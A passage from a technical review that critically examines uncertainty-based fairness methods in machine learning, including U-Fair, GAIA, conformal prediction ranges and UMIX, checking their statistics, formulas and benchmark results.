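| Equalised odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.17 |
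| Equal accuracy ratio | 1.25 | 0.95 |

All four ratios move closer to 1. The ordinary rule fails every test, while U-Fair passes three of them. Its accuracy is two points lower, which seems acceptable given the gain in fairness.

U-Fair's result looks less good when broken down by gender. If half of the people tested are women, an accuracy of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.25 mean that the ordinary rule classified 91% of women and 73% of men correctly. The same calculation for U-Fair gives 78% of women and 82% of men. The gap narrowed more through new mistakes on women than through fewer mistakes on men. In a test set like the one above, about three more women and two fewer men would get a wrong result.

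The test U-Fair fails, equal opportunity, is probably the one that matters most to patients. A ratio of 1.46 means, for example, that if the network detects 60% of depressed women, it detects only 41% of depressed men.

Training on all eight questions with equal weights came closer to equal opportunity on DAIC-WOZ than U-Fair did. On E-DAIC, equal weights were fairer by both demographic parity and equalised odds. The equalised odds ratio was 1.41 with equal weights and 5.00 with U-Fair, a very large disparity. Equalised odds involves two rates, so a single ratio doesn't show which of them is unequal. When a rate is close to zero for one gender, a few people can produce a ratio this large, so the 5.00 may be partly due to chance, as may U-Fair's improvements.

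Cheong and colleagues report that multitask training, in which a model learns the questions together, does not help consistently and makes some results worse. They also found that it could shrink the set of good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, the kind of frontier that Wang, Gao and colleagues used to measure aleatoric discrimination. Cheong and colleagues claim only that gender-specific weights ease these problems to some extent.

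### What a test on 47 people can show

With 47 people in the test set, the difference between accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 is less than one person. The fairness ratios are based on even fewer people. The test set has seven depressed women and seven depressed men, so each of them changes their group's true positive rate by 14 percentage points. If a network detects five of the women and four of the men, the ratio is 1.25 and the network fails, but detecting one more man would bring the ratio to 1. A rough 95% confidence interval around 1.25 would run from about 0.6 to 2.8.

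Cheong and colleagues used a single division of the data and gave no error bars. Repeating the training with different random seeds and data divisions would show how much the ratios vary by chance. Without these repeated runs, a change in the equal opportunity ratio from 1.70 to 1.46 is weak evidence that the second method is fairer.

Cheong and colleagues don't state the size of their test sets, so it is also unclear exactly whom they tested. The accuracies for individual questions on E-DAIC fit a test set of 56 people. The DAIC-WOZ accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 don't fit the standard test set of 47, where 37, 38 or 39 correct predictions give 0.79, 0.81 or 0.83. A test set of 44 or 45 would fit both, and the paper does list four people fewer than the full dataset. But no number of depressed people close to seven women and seven men gives an equal opportunity ratio of 1.70.

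They may have scored clips instead of people, as Wei and colleagues do in most of their results. That would explain the odd fractions, but it would not make the evidence much stronger, because clips of the same person are far from independent.

The results for single questions are even weaker. On the eighth question, about slow or restless movement, the F1 score is 0, which means the network correctly identified no one who had the symptom. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged people who have the symptom. Two of the paper's tables also give different F1 scores for U-Fair's overall diagnosis.

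Wei and colleagues' original network, which has no noise constants, classified 40 of the 47 people in the standard test set correctly (85%) when they combined each person's clips. It identified eight of the 14 depressed people and wrongly classified one other person as depressed. Its accuracy is higher than U-Fair's, but differences in data preparation could easily account for that.

### Weights that hardly differ between women and men

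Cheong and colleagues publish the weights that U-Fair learned, eight for women and eight for men on each of two datasets. The four sets add up to 8.02, 8.00, 7.93 and 8.05, so the average weight in each set is almost exactly 1. The totals for women and men differ by at most about 1.5%.

The formula gives no reason to expect this. If every weight settles at 1/(2L), a loss of 0.5 on each question gives a total of 8, a loss of 0.4 gives 10, and a loss of 0.8 gives 5. For all four totals to reach 8 without rescaling, women and men in both datasets would need very similar losses. It seems more likely that somebody rescaled each set of weights to average 1, although the paper doesn't mention it.

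Rescaling would matter a great deal. In the earlier example, losses of 0.8 and 0.4 gave weights of 0.625 and 1.25. If women had the higher loss on every question and men the lower, rescaling would set all sixteen weights to 1 and remove the difference between the genders. Only differences between questions within each gender would survive. (If Cheong and colleagues rescaled the weights just for publication, the weights used in training could still have favoured one gender.)

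If the published weights are accurate, U-Fair hardly lowered either group's overall weight. It therefore avoids the main danger of a noise constant for a whole group, which is that the worse-off group loses influence. But it also provides no evidence that lowering a noisy group's weight makes a classifier fairer. U-Fair mainly shifted weight between questions, for example from sleep to mood, and did so differently for women and men.

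It is not obvious how this would even out the final diagnoses. A question with a low weight counts less in training, so the network probably predicts its answer less accurately. But if U-Fair keeps Wei and colleagues' scoring, that answer can still add as many as three points to the total, like any other. A bad prediction could then push someone over the threshold of 10 or keep them below it.

### Would equal shares for the two genders do the same?

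U-Fair also differs from the ordinary rule in averaging the loss over the two genders, which could narrow the gaps even if the noise constants had no effect.

In the DAIC-WOZ training set, women are 41% of the participants. If U-Fair averages the loss within each gender, it raises women's share of the total loss to 50%, so each woman counts 1.43 times as much as each man. In E-DAIC, where men outnumber women by more, the factor would be about 1.6. These shifts are far larger than the 1.5% difference between the published totals.

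Cheong and colleagues did not test the averaging separately. Doing so would take one more training run, with the loss averaged by gender but only one noise constant per question. If that run had the same ratios as U-Fair, the extra constants would be unnecessary.

Earlier work on the same interviews shows that rebalancing alone can have a large effect. Wei and colleagues used voice-changing software to convert every recording to the other gender and trained on the balanced set. With audio alone, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 13.2 to 5.9 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 70% to 77%. But the F1 gap grew from 0.05 to 0.23 because F1 for men fell. With face data alone, the accuracy gap was under one point, which suggests most of the bias came from the voice.

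Bailey and Plumbley balanced the training set by discarding interviews until 14 remained in each combination of gender and diagnosis. They tried this with spectrograms (a standard summary of the pitches in a recording) and with the raw sound. The table gives F1 scores on the validation set before and after balancing.

| Input | Depressed women | Depressed men | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
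| Spectrogram | 0.64 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Raw sound, smaller network | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| Raw sound, larger network | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.63 |

Balancing improved the results for men and worsened them for women in all three cases, and with raw sound it reversed the gap. Bailey and Plumbley conclude that networks using the spectrogram had probably relied on signs of gender, so the scores on unbalanced data were too high. The validation set has only 12 depressed people, and discarding interviews cut the training set almost in half, which may explain some of the worse results.

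Their balancing makes depression equally common among women and men in training. U-Fair's averaging by gender leaves it at 39% among women and 22% among men, so a network trained with U-Fair can still learn that women are more often depressed.

Hu and colleagues try to remove the effect of that association. They train a small model to predict depression from gender alone, alongside a larger one that also uses the voice. For a new person, they calculate the combined prediction and subtract what the system would have predicted from gender without the voice. They report less gender bias and better detection than when they discard interviews or create artificial ones. They did not compare their method with U-Fair, so their results are not evidence for or against it. Their test set also favours any method that ignores gender, since depression is equally common among its women and men. In a population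 where more women are depressed, the subtraction might remove some useful information.

### The match with a large questionnaire study

Cheong and colleagues support their weights with one outside source, the largest study of the PHQ-8. They say its results agree with how difficult the eight questions were for their network, and they call this the first link between machine learning results and population research on the questionnaire.

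The study, *Reliability and cross-country equivalence of the 8-item version* (Arias de la Torre, Vilagut and colleagues, 2023), analysed the answers of 258,888 people in 27 European countries. For each question, it estimated a discrimination value, which is higher when the answers more sharply separate people with more depressive symptoms from people with fewer.

| Question | Discrimination |
|---|---|
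| Low mood | 3.42 |
| Lack of interest | 3.06 |
| Feelings of failure | 2.86 |
| Tiredness | 2.67 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2.55 |
| Slow or restless movement | 2.43 |
| Appetite | 2.22 |
| Sleep | 1.91 |

A network could plausibly do better on low mood than on sleep, because many people sleep badly without being depressed and a recording of someone talking contains few clues about how they sleep. But a discrimination value describes how an answer relates to the person's other answers, while a noise weight describes how well a network can predict the answer from a recording. If nearly everybody answers "not at all" to a question, the network can have a low loss on it, and give it a high weight, by always predicting 0. The F1 score of 0 on the question about movement shows that a network can miss a symptom entirely, whatever its loss.

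Eight questions are also very few for such a comparison. Two unrelated rankings of eight items often look similar, and a rank correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The order also varies between countries. In Romania, the question about movement had the highest value.

Arias de la Torre and colleagues also tested whether the questions work the same way for both sexes, which bears more directly on U-Fair. They found that the answers relate to overall depression in an equivalent way for women and men. This removes one possible reason for gender-specific weights, that the same answer means something different in a woman and a man. Another possible reason remains, because depressed women and men could give equivalent answers and still differ in the speech and movement that the network has to process.

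### Equal coverage instead of equal errors

Li and Zhou (2025), in *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, also predict depression, but define fairness differently. They cite U-Fair as sharing their motivation, but describe its use of uncertainty as heuristic and want a method with a statistical guarantee. They predict the questionnaire total as a range, such as 3 to 15, instead of a yes or no. They aim for the range to contain the true score equally often for women and men, and at least 90% of the time for both.

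They build the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses held-out people to correct a model's stated uncertainty.

1. Train a network to predict 99 quantiles of the score, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The 5th and 95th form a first range.
2. For each held-out person, measure how far the true score lies outside the range, or how far inside it.
3. Widen or narrow all ranges by the amount that makes 90% of them contain the true score.
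4. Divide the held-out people by gender and by level of depression, and compare how often the ranges are right for women and for men.
5. Narrow the ranges for the gender with the higher coverage and widen them for the other, about one person at a time. At each step, choose the level of depression where narrowing saves the most width or widening adds the least.

The table gives their audio-only results on DAIC-WOZ. The two existing fairness methods also adjust ranges, one by making the predictions for the two genders more alike and the other by evening out coverage.

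| | Women covered | Men covered | Gap | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | 91.3% | 95.6% | 4.24 | 20.0 |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | 93.1% | 95.3% | 2.23 | 19.5 |
| Existing method, similar predictions | 96.0% | 94.2% | 1.86 | 20.1 |
| Existing method, equal coverage | 94.2% | 97.0% | 2.77 | 22.0 |
| Li and Zhou's method | 92.2% | 92.7% | 0.48 | 19.8 |

Their method has the smallest gap. Yet the version without steps 4 and 5 covered women and men more often, with slightly narrower ranges, so on this dataset the fairness steps made the ranges worse for both genders in exchange for making them equal. The size of the gap is also hard to take literally. In the standard test set, one person is about four percentage points of a gender's coverage, which is more than any difference between the methods' gaps. (The paper also prints the same width and the same gap,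 19.77 and 0.48, for a different dataset of videos, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.)

A bigger problem is that the ranges cover nearly 20 points on average, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Any range that wide within the scale includes the threshold of 10, so a doctor cannot use it to determine whether the patient is depressed. A program that always answered "between 0 and 24" would be right for every patient, so it would show no gap between women and men.

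The ranges at least show the limits of the prediction, whereas a yes-or-no classifier such as U-Fair would still give an answer. Li and Zhou also don't have to decide whether women's or men's data are noisier, because their correction responds to all errors, whether these come from ambiguous interviews or from a shortage of records. It widens the ranges of the gender with the larger errors without reducing that gender's influence on training. However, it doesn't make anyone's prediction more accurate. If the network is worse at estimating depression in men, men only get wider ranges.

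## Weighting each case by its ambiguity (GAIA)

U-Fair gives every woman's answer to a question the same weight, however clear her interview is. GAIA, the method of Tahir and colleagues, gives each case its own weight. They reason that a classifier cannot get much better at predicting ambiguous cases, but can still spread its mistakes on them more evenly between groups. On clear cases, a classifier that is nearly always right makes too few mistakes for the groups to differ much. Training should therefore aim for accuracy on clear cases and equality on ambiguous ones.

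### Resampled batches

Networks learn from small batches of cases. For each batch, GAIA draws a random number *p* between 0 and 1 and makes about that share of the cases positive, so one batch might be 80% positive and the next 30%. This stops the network from favouring the more common label. A second version also varies each group's share of the batch, and aims to stop the network from relying on the link between group and label.

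The second version cannot remove the association between group and illness. Its formula multiplies a case's chance of selection by one factor for its group and another for its label, which changes how many group B patients and how many ill patients are in a batch. In the earlier hospital example, 40 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B are ill. If the batches contain equal shares of both groups and both labels, 62% of group A's patients in them are ill and 38% of group B's. The odds of illness are still 2.67 times as high in group A as in group B. The older weighting scheme that Ionescu and colleagues studied does remove the association.

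Resampling also changes the quantity that GAIA is meant to measure. Over many batches, half the cases are positive. If only 20% of real cases are positive, a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.1 looks like a 0.31 in the resampled data, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.62. A patient with a true probability of 0.5 looks like a 0.8, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The less ambiguous patient now appears to be the more ambiguous one. *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (2023) is one of the few works to measure a related effect. It reports that fairness methods that alter the data before training generally increase the aleatoric part of the instability in a model's predictions.

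### The weight and the loss

A Bayesian network trained on these batches with Bayes by Backprop makes several predictions per case, and their average entropy is the aleatoric estimate *u*. Tahir and colleagues expect the resampling to separate this estimate better from epistemic uncertainty, but they report no test of the separation. A second, ordinary classifier then learns the task, with *u* as an extra input. The weight for each case is

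β(u) = [ (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min) ]^k,

where the developer chooses the two limits and the exponent *k*. The loss has two terms:

L = CE(all cases, β) + | CE(group 0, 1 − β) − CE(group 1, 1 − β) |.

CE is the average cross-entropy, with each case's loss multiplied by the weight in the brackets. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a gap in loss between the groups.

The weight β multiplies the accuracy term and rises with ambiguity. The paper's text describes the reverse, a loss that "maximizes utility for the samples with low aleatoric uncertainty". The next table shows the difference for limits of 0 and 0.693 and *k* = 1. The fairness term's weight is one minus each weight shown.

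| Probability of sepsis | Entropy | Accuracy weight as printed | Accuracy weight as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Under the printed formula, the classifier learns accuracy almost entirely from the patients it can learn least from. No positive value of *k* reverses this, but swapping β and 1 − β would, so a notation error seems the most likely explanation. However, Tahir and colleagues print the same formulas in their August 2023 preprint and in the conference version that October. The instructions in their code repository explain how to run the experiments but don't mention the formula. The loss function in the code determines which rule produced the published results, so it is the place to start for anyone who wants to reuse GAIA.

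The rule as described also has a weakness. Suppose the ambiguous patients in group A have a true probability of sepsis of 0.5, and those in group B have 0.8. Perfect predictions give average losses of 0.69 and 0.50, a gap of 0.19 that comes entirely from noise. With equal weights on all these patients, a classifier can close the gap by predicting 0.5 for everyone. This makes predictions worse for group B and no better for group A. The accuracy term would normally penalize this, but the rule by design gives that term less weight for ambiguous cases.

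### Two theorems

Tahir and colleagues describe GAIA as "theoretically guaranteed" to improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The guarantee depends on two theorems, and neither proof works as written.

According to the first theorem, accuracy approaches random chance, which is 1/C for C classes, as aleatoric uncertainty goes to infinity. But entropy cannot go to infinity, because its maximum is log C, or 0.693 for two classes. Letting the entropy approach that maximum instead would repair the statement. If the true entropy is 0.693 for every case, each label is a fair coin toss and no classifier can beat 50% accuracy.

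The repaired version holds for the true entropy, but the theorem is about the entropy of the model's predictions. A model that always gave the correct class a probability of 0.51 would have nearly the maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. Something close to this happened with Kuzucu and colleagues' artificial dataset, where the network classified one group with 95% accuracy despite a very high aleatoric estimate.

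The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest possible error rate for a given amount of noise. For two classes it is H(ε) ≥ H(Y | X), where ε is the error rate. If the noise is 0.35 nats, at least 11% of predictions will be wrong. The inequality sets an upper limit on accuracy, although the paper calls it a lower bound. It doesn't support the other half of the argument, that accuracy on clear cases approaches 100%. Low noise makes high accuracy possible, but a network whose training data includes only six patients with sickle-cell disease may still misclassify another patient with the disease.

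According to the second theorem, the gap in cross-entropy between groups is proportional to the average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In the proof, the difference in loss for positive cases is −log(p₁/p₂), and its proportionality to the gap in true positive rates is asserted without a derivation. A change in probability that doesn't cross the threshold changes the cross-entropy but not the true positive rate.

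Two examples show that the proportionality can fail. In the first, a classifier gives every ill patient in group A a probability of 0.95 and every ill patient in group B 0.55. It flags them all, so the true positive rates are equal, but the average loss is 0.05 in group A and 0.60 in group B. In the second, the classifier gives every ill patient in group A 0.6, half of those in group B 0.9, and the other half 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, but the classifier flags all the ill patients in group A and only half of those in group B.

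GAIA's fairness term also mixes positive and negative cases. A group can have higher losses than other groups on ill patients and lower losses on healthy ones, and the two differences can cancel. For the same reason, the sepsis classifier had equal accuracy across groups but unequal true positive rates. Reducing the gap in loss may still reduce the gap in error rates on many datasets, but only experiments can show whether it does.

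### Income, credit and faces

Tahir and colleagues tested GAIA on the Adult census records (48,842 people), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and CelebA (202,599 photographs of celebrities), with women and men as the groups in each. For Adult and German Credit, the final classifier was a logistic regression, which is a neural classifier with no hidden layers. Such a model usually can't fit every training case, so loss weights should have a lasting effect.

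They compared GAIA with seven existing fairness methods on Adult and German Credit and plotted the results. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. They report that GAIA combined balanced accuracy and fairness better than the other methods in most comparisons. The Bayesian network trained on resampled batches without GAIA's loss was already competitive, but GAIA had higher balanced accuracy and about the same fairness.

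This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aleatoric weights, because the two models have different architectures and only GAIA's loss penalises a gap between groups. The paper doesn't test the same logistic regression and two-part loss with a constant weight for every case, which would show whether ambiguity matters. If the constant weight did as well, neither the Bayesian network nor the choice to make ambiguous cases count for more or less would matter.

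The German Credit results have a more basic problem. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, the popular release of this dataset combines sex and marital status in one variable and has incorrect documentation. One code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. The survey calls experiments that claim to do so "noisy at best". GAIA's fairness results on this dataset may therefore not compare women with men. The Adult data do record sex, but the survey warns that accuracy and fairness on them are very sensitive to the arbitrary income threshold of $50,000.

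The paper gives figures for CelebA. FairBatch adjusts which cases go into each batch to make the model fairer, and FairMixup trains on blends of different cases. The numbers in brackets are presumably standard deviations across runs. The last row is twice the average odds difference minus the equal opportunity difference.

| | FairBatch | FairMixup | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.562 (0.138) | 0.549 (0.035) | 0.602 (0.065) |
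| Average odds difference | 0.047 (0.105) | 0.041 (0.032) | 0.108 (0.068) |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.035 (0.077) | 0.044 (0.040) | 0.021 (0.018) |
| Implied gap in false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

GAIA has the highest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap in true positive rates. But its average odds difference is more than twice either rival's, because its false positive rates differ by almost 20 percentage points between women and men. It is clearly the least fair of the three by equalised odds. Tahir and colleagues suggest that FairMixup did better on this measure because its predictions are closer to random, and random predictions are fair. That is plausible, but random predictions would also have equal true positive rates, so by the same argument FairMixup should have had a smaller gap in true positive rates than GAIA.

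The differences are also small compared with the spreads. GAIA's balanced accuracy is 0.04 higher than FairBatch's, while FairBatch's own results vary by 0.138. All three methods perform so close to guessing that a developer would probably not want to use any of them.

### Leaving out the uncertain cases

Tahir and colleagues tested their central idea directly by removing the cases with the highest aleatoric estimates from Adult and German Credit and evaluating GAIA on the rest. As they removed more cases, up to about 80%, accuracy rose and the gap between women and men shrank. They take this as evidence that ambiguous cases cause much of the unfairness.

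The result fits that explanation, but some of it is almost automatic, because a classifier that makes hardly any mistakes has few that could differ between groups. The gap was also very small from the start, since the scale of the plot ends at 0.025. And removing cases doesn't make decisions about the people removed any fairer, because somebody still has to decide whether to lend to them.

In their *FairlyUncertain* benchmark, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested the same idea more broadly, on ten datasets. Five have yes-or-no outcomes, including Adult and German Credit. The benchmark requires uncertainty estimates to be calibrated, meaning that they match the variation in outcomes, and consistent, meaning that they change little when the model's settings change slightly. The best estimate overall was √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the label, where *p* is the probability predicted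 by a single model. Three estimates based on disagreement between models were much less well calibrated, partly because two of them were never meant to be standard deviations.

They then let the models abstain on the most uncertain cases. Error rates fell, but the effect on demographic parity and equalised odds was erratic and similar to that of abstaining at random. The table shows their results for predicting income from recent US census survey data.

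| | Error rate | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Abstains at random | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 88% |
| Abstains when √(p(1 − p)) is high | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Separate thresholds for each group | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 100% |

Abstaining on uncertain cases lowered the error rate by four points but left the same equalised odds gap as abstaining at random. Choosing separate thresholds for the two groups roughly halved the original gap and still gave everyone a decision. The gaps have standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.15 means little.

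The demographic parity result is less surprising, since even perfect predictions fail that test when one group has more high earners. The equalised odds result is the relevant one for GAIA. Tahir and colleagues removed far more cases and started from a model trained to be fair, so this result doesn't refute their experiment. Rosenblatt and Witter used XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and they cite GAIA but didn't test it. But their findings cover more data and suggest that dropping ambiguous cases doesn't reliably make a classifier fairer. Mehta and colleagues had similarly mixed results with medical images.

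They also checked which people the models abstained on. The features that differed most between the remaining people and the whole population tended to be protected ones, such as sex and marital status. The differences were small, except when they used √(p(1 − p)) on Adult. A gap that shrinks on Adult after abstention may therefore partly reflect a change in who remains.

For models that predict a quantity, Rosenblatt and Witter conclude, more optimistically, that good noise estimates improve fairness by themselves. They compare the distributions of predictions in the two groups after adding random noise of the size the model estimates for each person. On data about law students, the largest difference between the groups' distributions fell from 0.965 for an ordinary model to 0.196 for one that also predicted its noise, while the difference in the students' actual outcomes was 0.484. But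 adding noise makes any two groups look more alike, and a model that estimated enormous noise for everyone would score close to zero. The lower score therefore depends on how fairness is measured, and the predictions for individual students may not have become better or more equal.

### Job seekers in Germany

*Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer, 2022), which appeared the year before GAIA, also used aleatoric uncertainty for fairness, but when making decisions. Employment agencies predict who is likely to stay unemployed for more than a year so that they can offer those people extra support. Kaiser and colleagues trained a model on 86,692 spells of unemployment from 2015 and tested it on 89,710 from 2016.

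Their model predicts the expected length of a person's unemployment and its variance. It is simple enough that one can see how membership in each group affects both predictions.

| | Expected length | Variance | Variance ÷ expected length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| German women | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Non-German men | 1.42 | 2.74 | 1.36 |
| Non-German women | 1.50 | 2.99 | 1.33 |

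The first two columns are the model's values with all other features set to zero. The paper inverts the ratio in the last column, but its figures match the version here. Long spells vary more than short ones, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Relative to the expected length, the variance is about a third higher for non-Germans and almost the same for women and men. Kaiser and colleagues think this suggests that the records contain less information about non-Germans. If so, an agency could look for features that predict their chances better. But Kaiser and colleagues didn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so a shortage of records or a poorly fitting model could explain some of the difference.

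The model then classifies only the clearer cases. With a threshold δ of 0.2, for example, it classifies people whose probability of long-term unemployment is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and everyone else goes to a caseworker. When the model classified every case, accuracy was lowest for non-German women. As more cases went to caseworkers, the model's accuracy rose and the differences in accuracy between groups shrank somewhat.

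Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 12.8% of the unemployment spells in the test data lasted more than a year. A program that always predicted a short spell would be 87% accurate but would never identify anyone at risk of a long one. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that their models had trouble detecting people who stayed unemployed that long. They hope that caseworkers will find these people among the uncertain cases, but they didn't test whether caseworkers decide more accurately or more fairly. Non-German men and women were also sent to caseworkers at different rates, which could help or harm them depending on how good those caseworkers are.

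Like Li and Zhou's prediction ranges, this approach avoids the question of whether noise should raise or lower a loss weight.

### Work since GAIA

*Demystifying Algorithmic Fairness in an Uncertain World* (Cheng, 2024), a summary of a conference talk by one of GAIA's three authors, repeats the claim of a theoretical guarantee. The talk also covered newer work on prediction ranges that contain the true value equally often for groups with similar outcomes, an aim close to Li and Zhou's for depression scores. Arizona State University has offered GAIA for licensing through a Skysong Innovations listing, *Enhancing Fairness Through Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2024). The listing says that low aleatoric uncertainty "ensures data is equitable and accurate", which is much stronger than any claim in the paper. Biased records can be consistent. For example, if doctors overlooked every case of sepsis in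 group B, the group's labels would have no noise.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) study the uncertainty of the fairness measure itself in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*. They cite GAIA as one of a few attempts to bring uncertainty into fairness, and note that most research still reports a single fairness score for a single model. They argue that the risk of using an unfair model depends on how much that score could vary.

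Panero and colleagues estimate the variation by drawing a random sample of the records, splitting it into training and validation parts, and then resampling the training part many times, fitting a new model each time. They score each model's fairness and accuracy on the validation part. The developer can then see how often the procedure produces a model that is too unfair to use. Panero and colleagues suggest penalising such models much more heavily than models that are fairer than necessary, because those lose only some accuracy.

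On CelebA, FairBatch's average odds difference was 0.047 with a spread of 0.105, so some of its runs must have been far less fair than the average. A developer who trained it only once could have ended up with one of those runs.

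## Weighting by epistemic uncertainty or by the worst group's loss

U-Fair and GAIA base their weights on noise estimates. Other methods give extra weight to cases that the network has not learned well, or to the group with the highest loss. These methods tend to raise the weight of a group on which the network performs badly, whereas dividing by a noise estimate lowers it.

### More weight where networks disagree

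Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, multiply the loss on each training case by

(1 + σ)^κ,

where σ measures how much several networks disagree about the correct class, and the developer chooses the constant κ. They cite Ali and colleagues' view that only epistemic errors need equalising. If M networks give the correct class probabilities pₘ, with an average of μ, then

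σ = (1/M) √( Σ (pₘ − μ)² ).

Suppose five networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Then σ is 0.16, and the weight is 1.16 with κ = 1 or 2.10 with κ = 5. If all five give 0.5, the weight is 1, so an ambiguous case gets no extra weight. Neither does a case that all five get confidently wrong. (The paper calls κ = 1 the normal weighting, but by its formula only κ = 0 gives every case the same weight.)

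All the networks come from one training run. The size of the training steps rises and falls in cycles, with large steps that move the network to a new solution and small steps that explore around it. During the small steps, the method saves the network's predictions for every training case over five passes through the data. The spread of these predictions determines the weights in the next cycle.

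The main test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the training images were grey in five of the ten classes, and only 5% were grey in the other five. A network can therefore use the lack of colour to guess the class, but this fails on test images where colour and class are unrelated. The bias score in the table is 0 if the network assigns equal numbers of grey and colour test images to each class.

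| | Uses colour labels in training | Bias score | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 0.074 | 88.5% | 13.1 |
| Bayesian network, equal weights | No | 0.060 | 88.1% | not given |
| Bayesian network, epistemic weights | No | 0.035 | 89.2% | 12.1 |
| Oversampling of rare combinations | Yes | 0.066 | 89.1% | 12.6 |
| Separate outputs for grey and colour images | Yes | 0.004 | 92.9% | 1.1 |

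The full method more than halved the bias score even though colour was not specified as the source of the bias, but about a third of the improvement came from the Bayesian network alone. The equal opportunity gap fell by only one point. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that most methods in which the source of the bias is specified do better.

One reason may be that disagreement is a weak sign of a disadvantaged case. Images with the unusual colouring for their class made up 5% of the data and 20% of the most uncertain tenth, so four-fifths of the images that gained the most weight were of other kinds.

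Not needing group labels is still an advantage. In a face detection test, the network learned from photographs of celebrities and was tested on a much more varied collection. The faces with the highest uncertainty tended to have unusual lighting or poses, or to be partly covered, and few datasets record these features. The detection gap narrowed for every demographic subgroup. However, the Bayesian network trained for 120 passes and the ordinary one for 30, so the weights may not explain all of the difference. Raising κ beyond its best value made detection worse, probably because the network began to memorise the heavily weighted images.

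The method did less well on three other collections of images with misleading clues, where Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) compared it with an ordinary network in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*. On test images without those clues, the method's accuracy on the first collection was 34.4%, against 36.8% for the ordinary network. It was 34.4% against 35.6% on the second and 52.1% against 51.3% on the third. They attribute the method's weakness to overfitting and propose retraining only the last layers of the network. This was more accurate than the older method on all three collections, but still slightly worse than the ordinary network on the second.

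Epistemic weights also depend on disagreement between the networks. In Young's simulations, the networks in each ensemble agreed almost perfectly on cases they had learned nothing about. A demographic group made up of such cases would have a σ close to zero and get no extra weight, even though it would need it most.

### Counting mistakes during training

A cheaper sign of a poorly learned case is how often the network gets it wrong during training. Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, train an ordinary network, skip the early passes through the data, and record the share *u* of later passes in which the network misclassifies each case. The case's weight is then

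w = 1 + ηu,

where the developer chooses η. A second network trains with these weights on blended images. A blend might be 70% one image and 30% another, and its loss is the same mixture of the losses for the two labels, each multiplied by its own case's weight. Because the blends keep changing, the network cannot easily memorise them. This is meant to solve the problem that Byrd and Lipton found, that weights lose their effect once a network fits every training case.

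The best-known test is Waterbirds, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images show the birds in front of their usual background, so a network can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The largest combination of bird and background has 3,498 training images, and the smallest has 56. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-off group for Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities) and CivilComments (detecting abusive online comments). JTT, an earlier method, trains one network, then gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong. Reweighted mixup, from *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023), extends UMIX to use group labels when they are available.

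| | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Blending without weights | No | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| JTT | No | 86.0% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
| UMIX | No | 90.0% | 85.3% | 70.1% |
| Group weights without blending | Yes | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Reweighted mixup | Yes | 91.6% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

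These gains are much larger than those from weighting by disagreement. On Waterbirds and CelebA, blending alone did not improve accuracy for the worst-off group, so the weights are essential there. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97% with ordinary training to 93% with UMIX, which seems acceptable given that the worst group's accuracy rose by 26 points. UMIX used group labels to choose among the trained models, but without them its worst-group accuracy was still 88.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA.

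However, Han and colleagues assume that the training data contain no aleatoric noise, because they consider it usually intractable to tell a noisy case from a case in a minority group. This assumption is fairly safe for photographs of birds. In hospital records, a case with a wrong diagnosis would be misclassified in nearly every pass and get almost the highest possible weight, so the second network would train hardest on the mislabelled cases.

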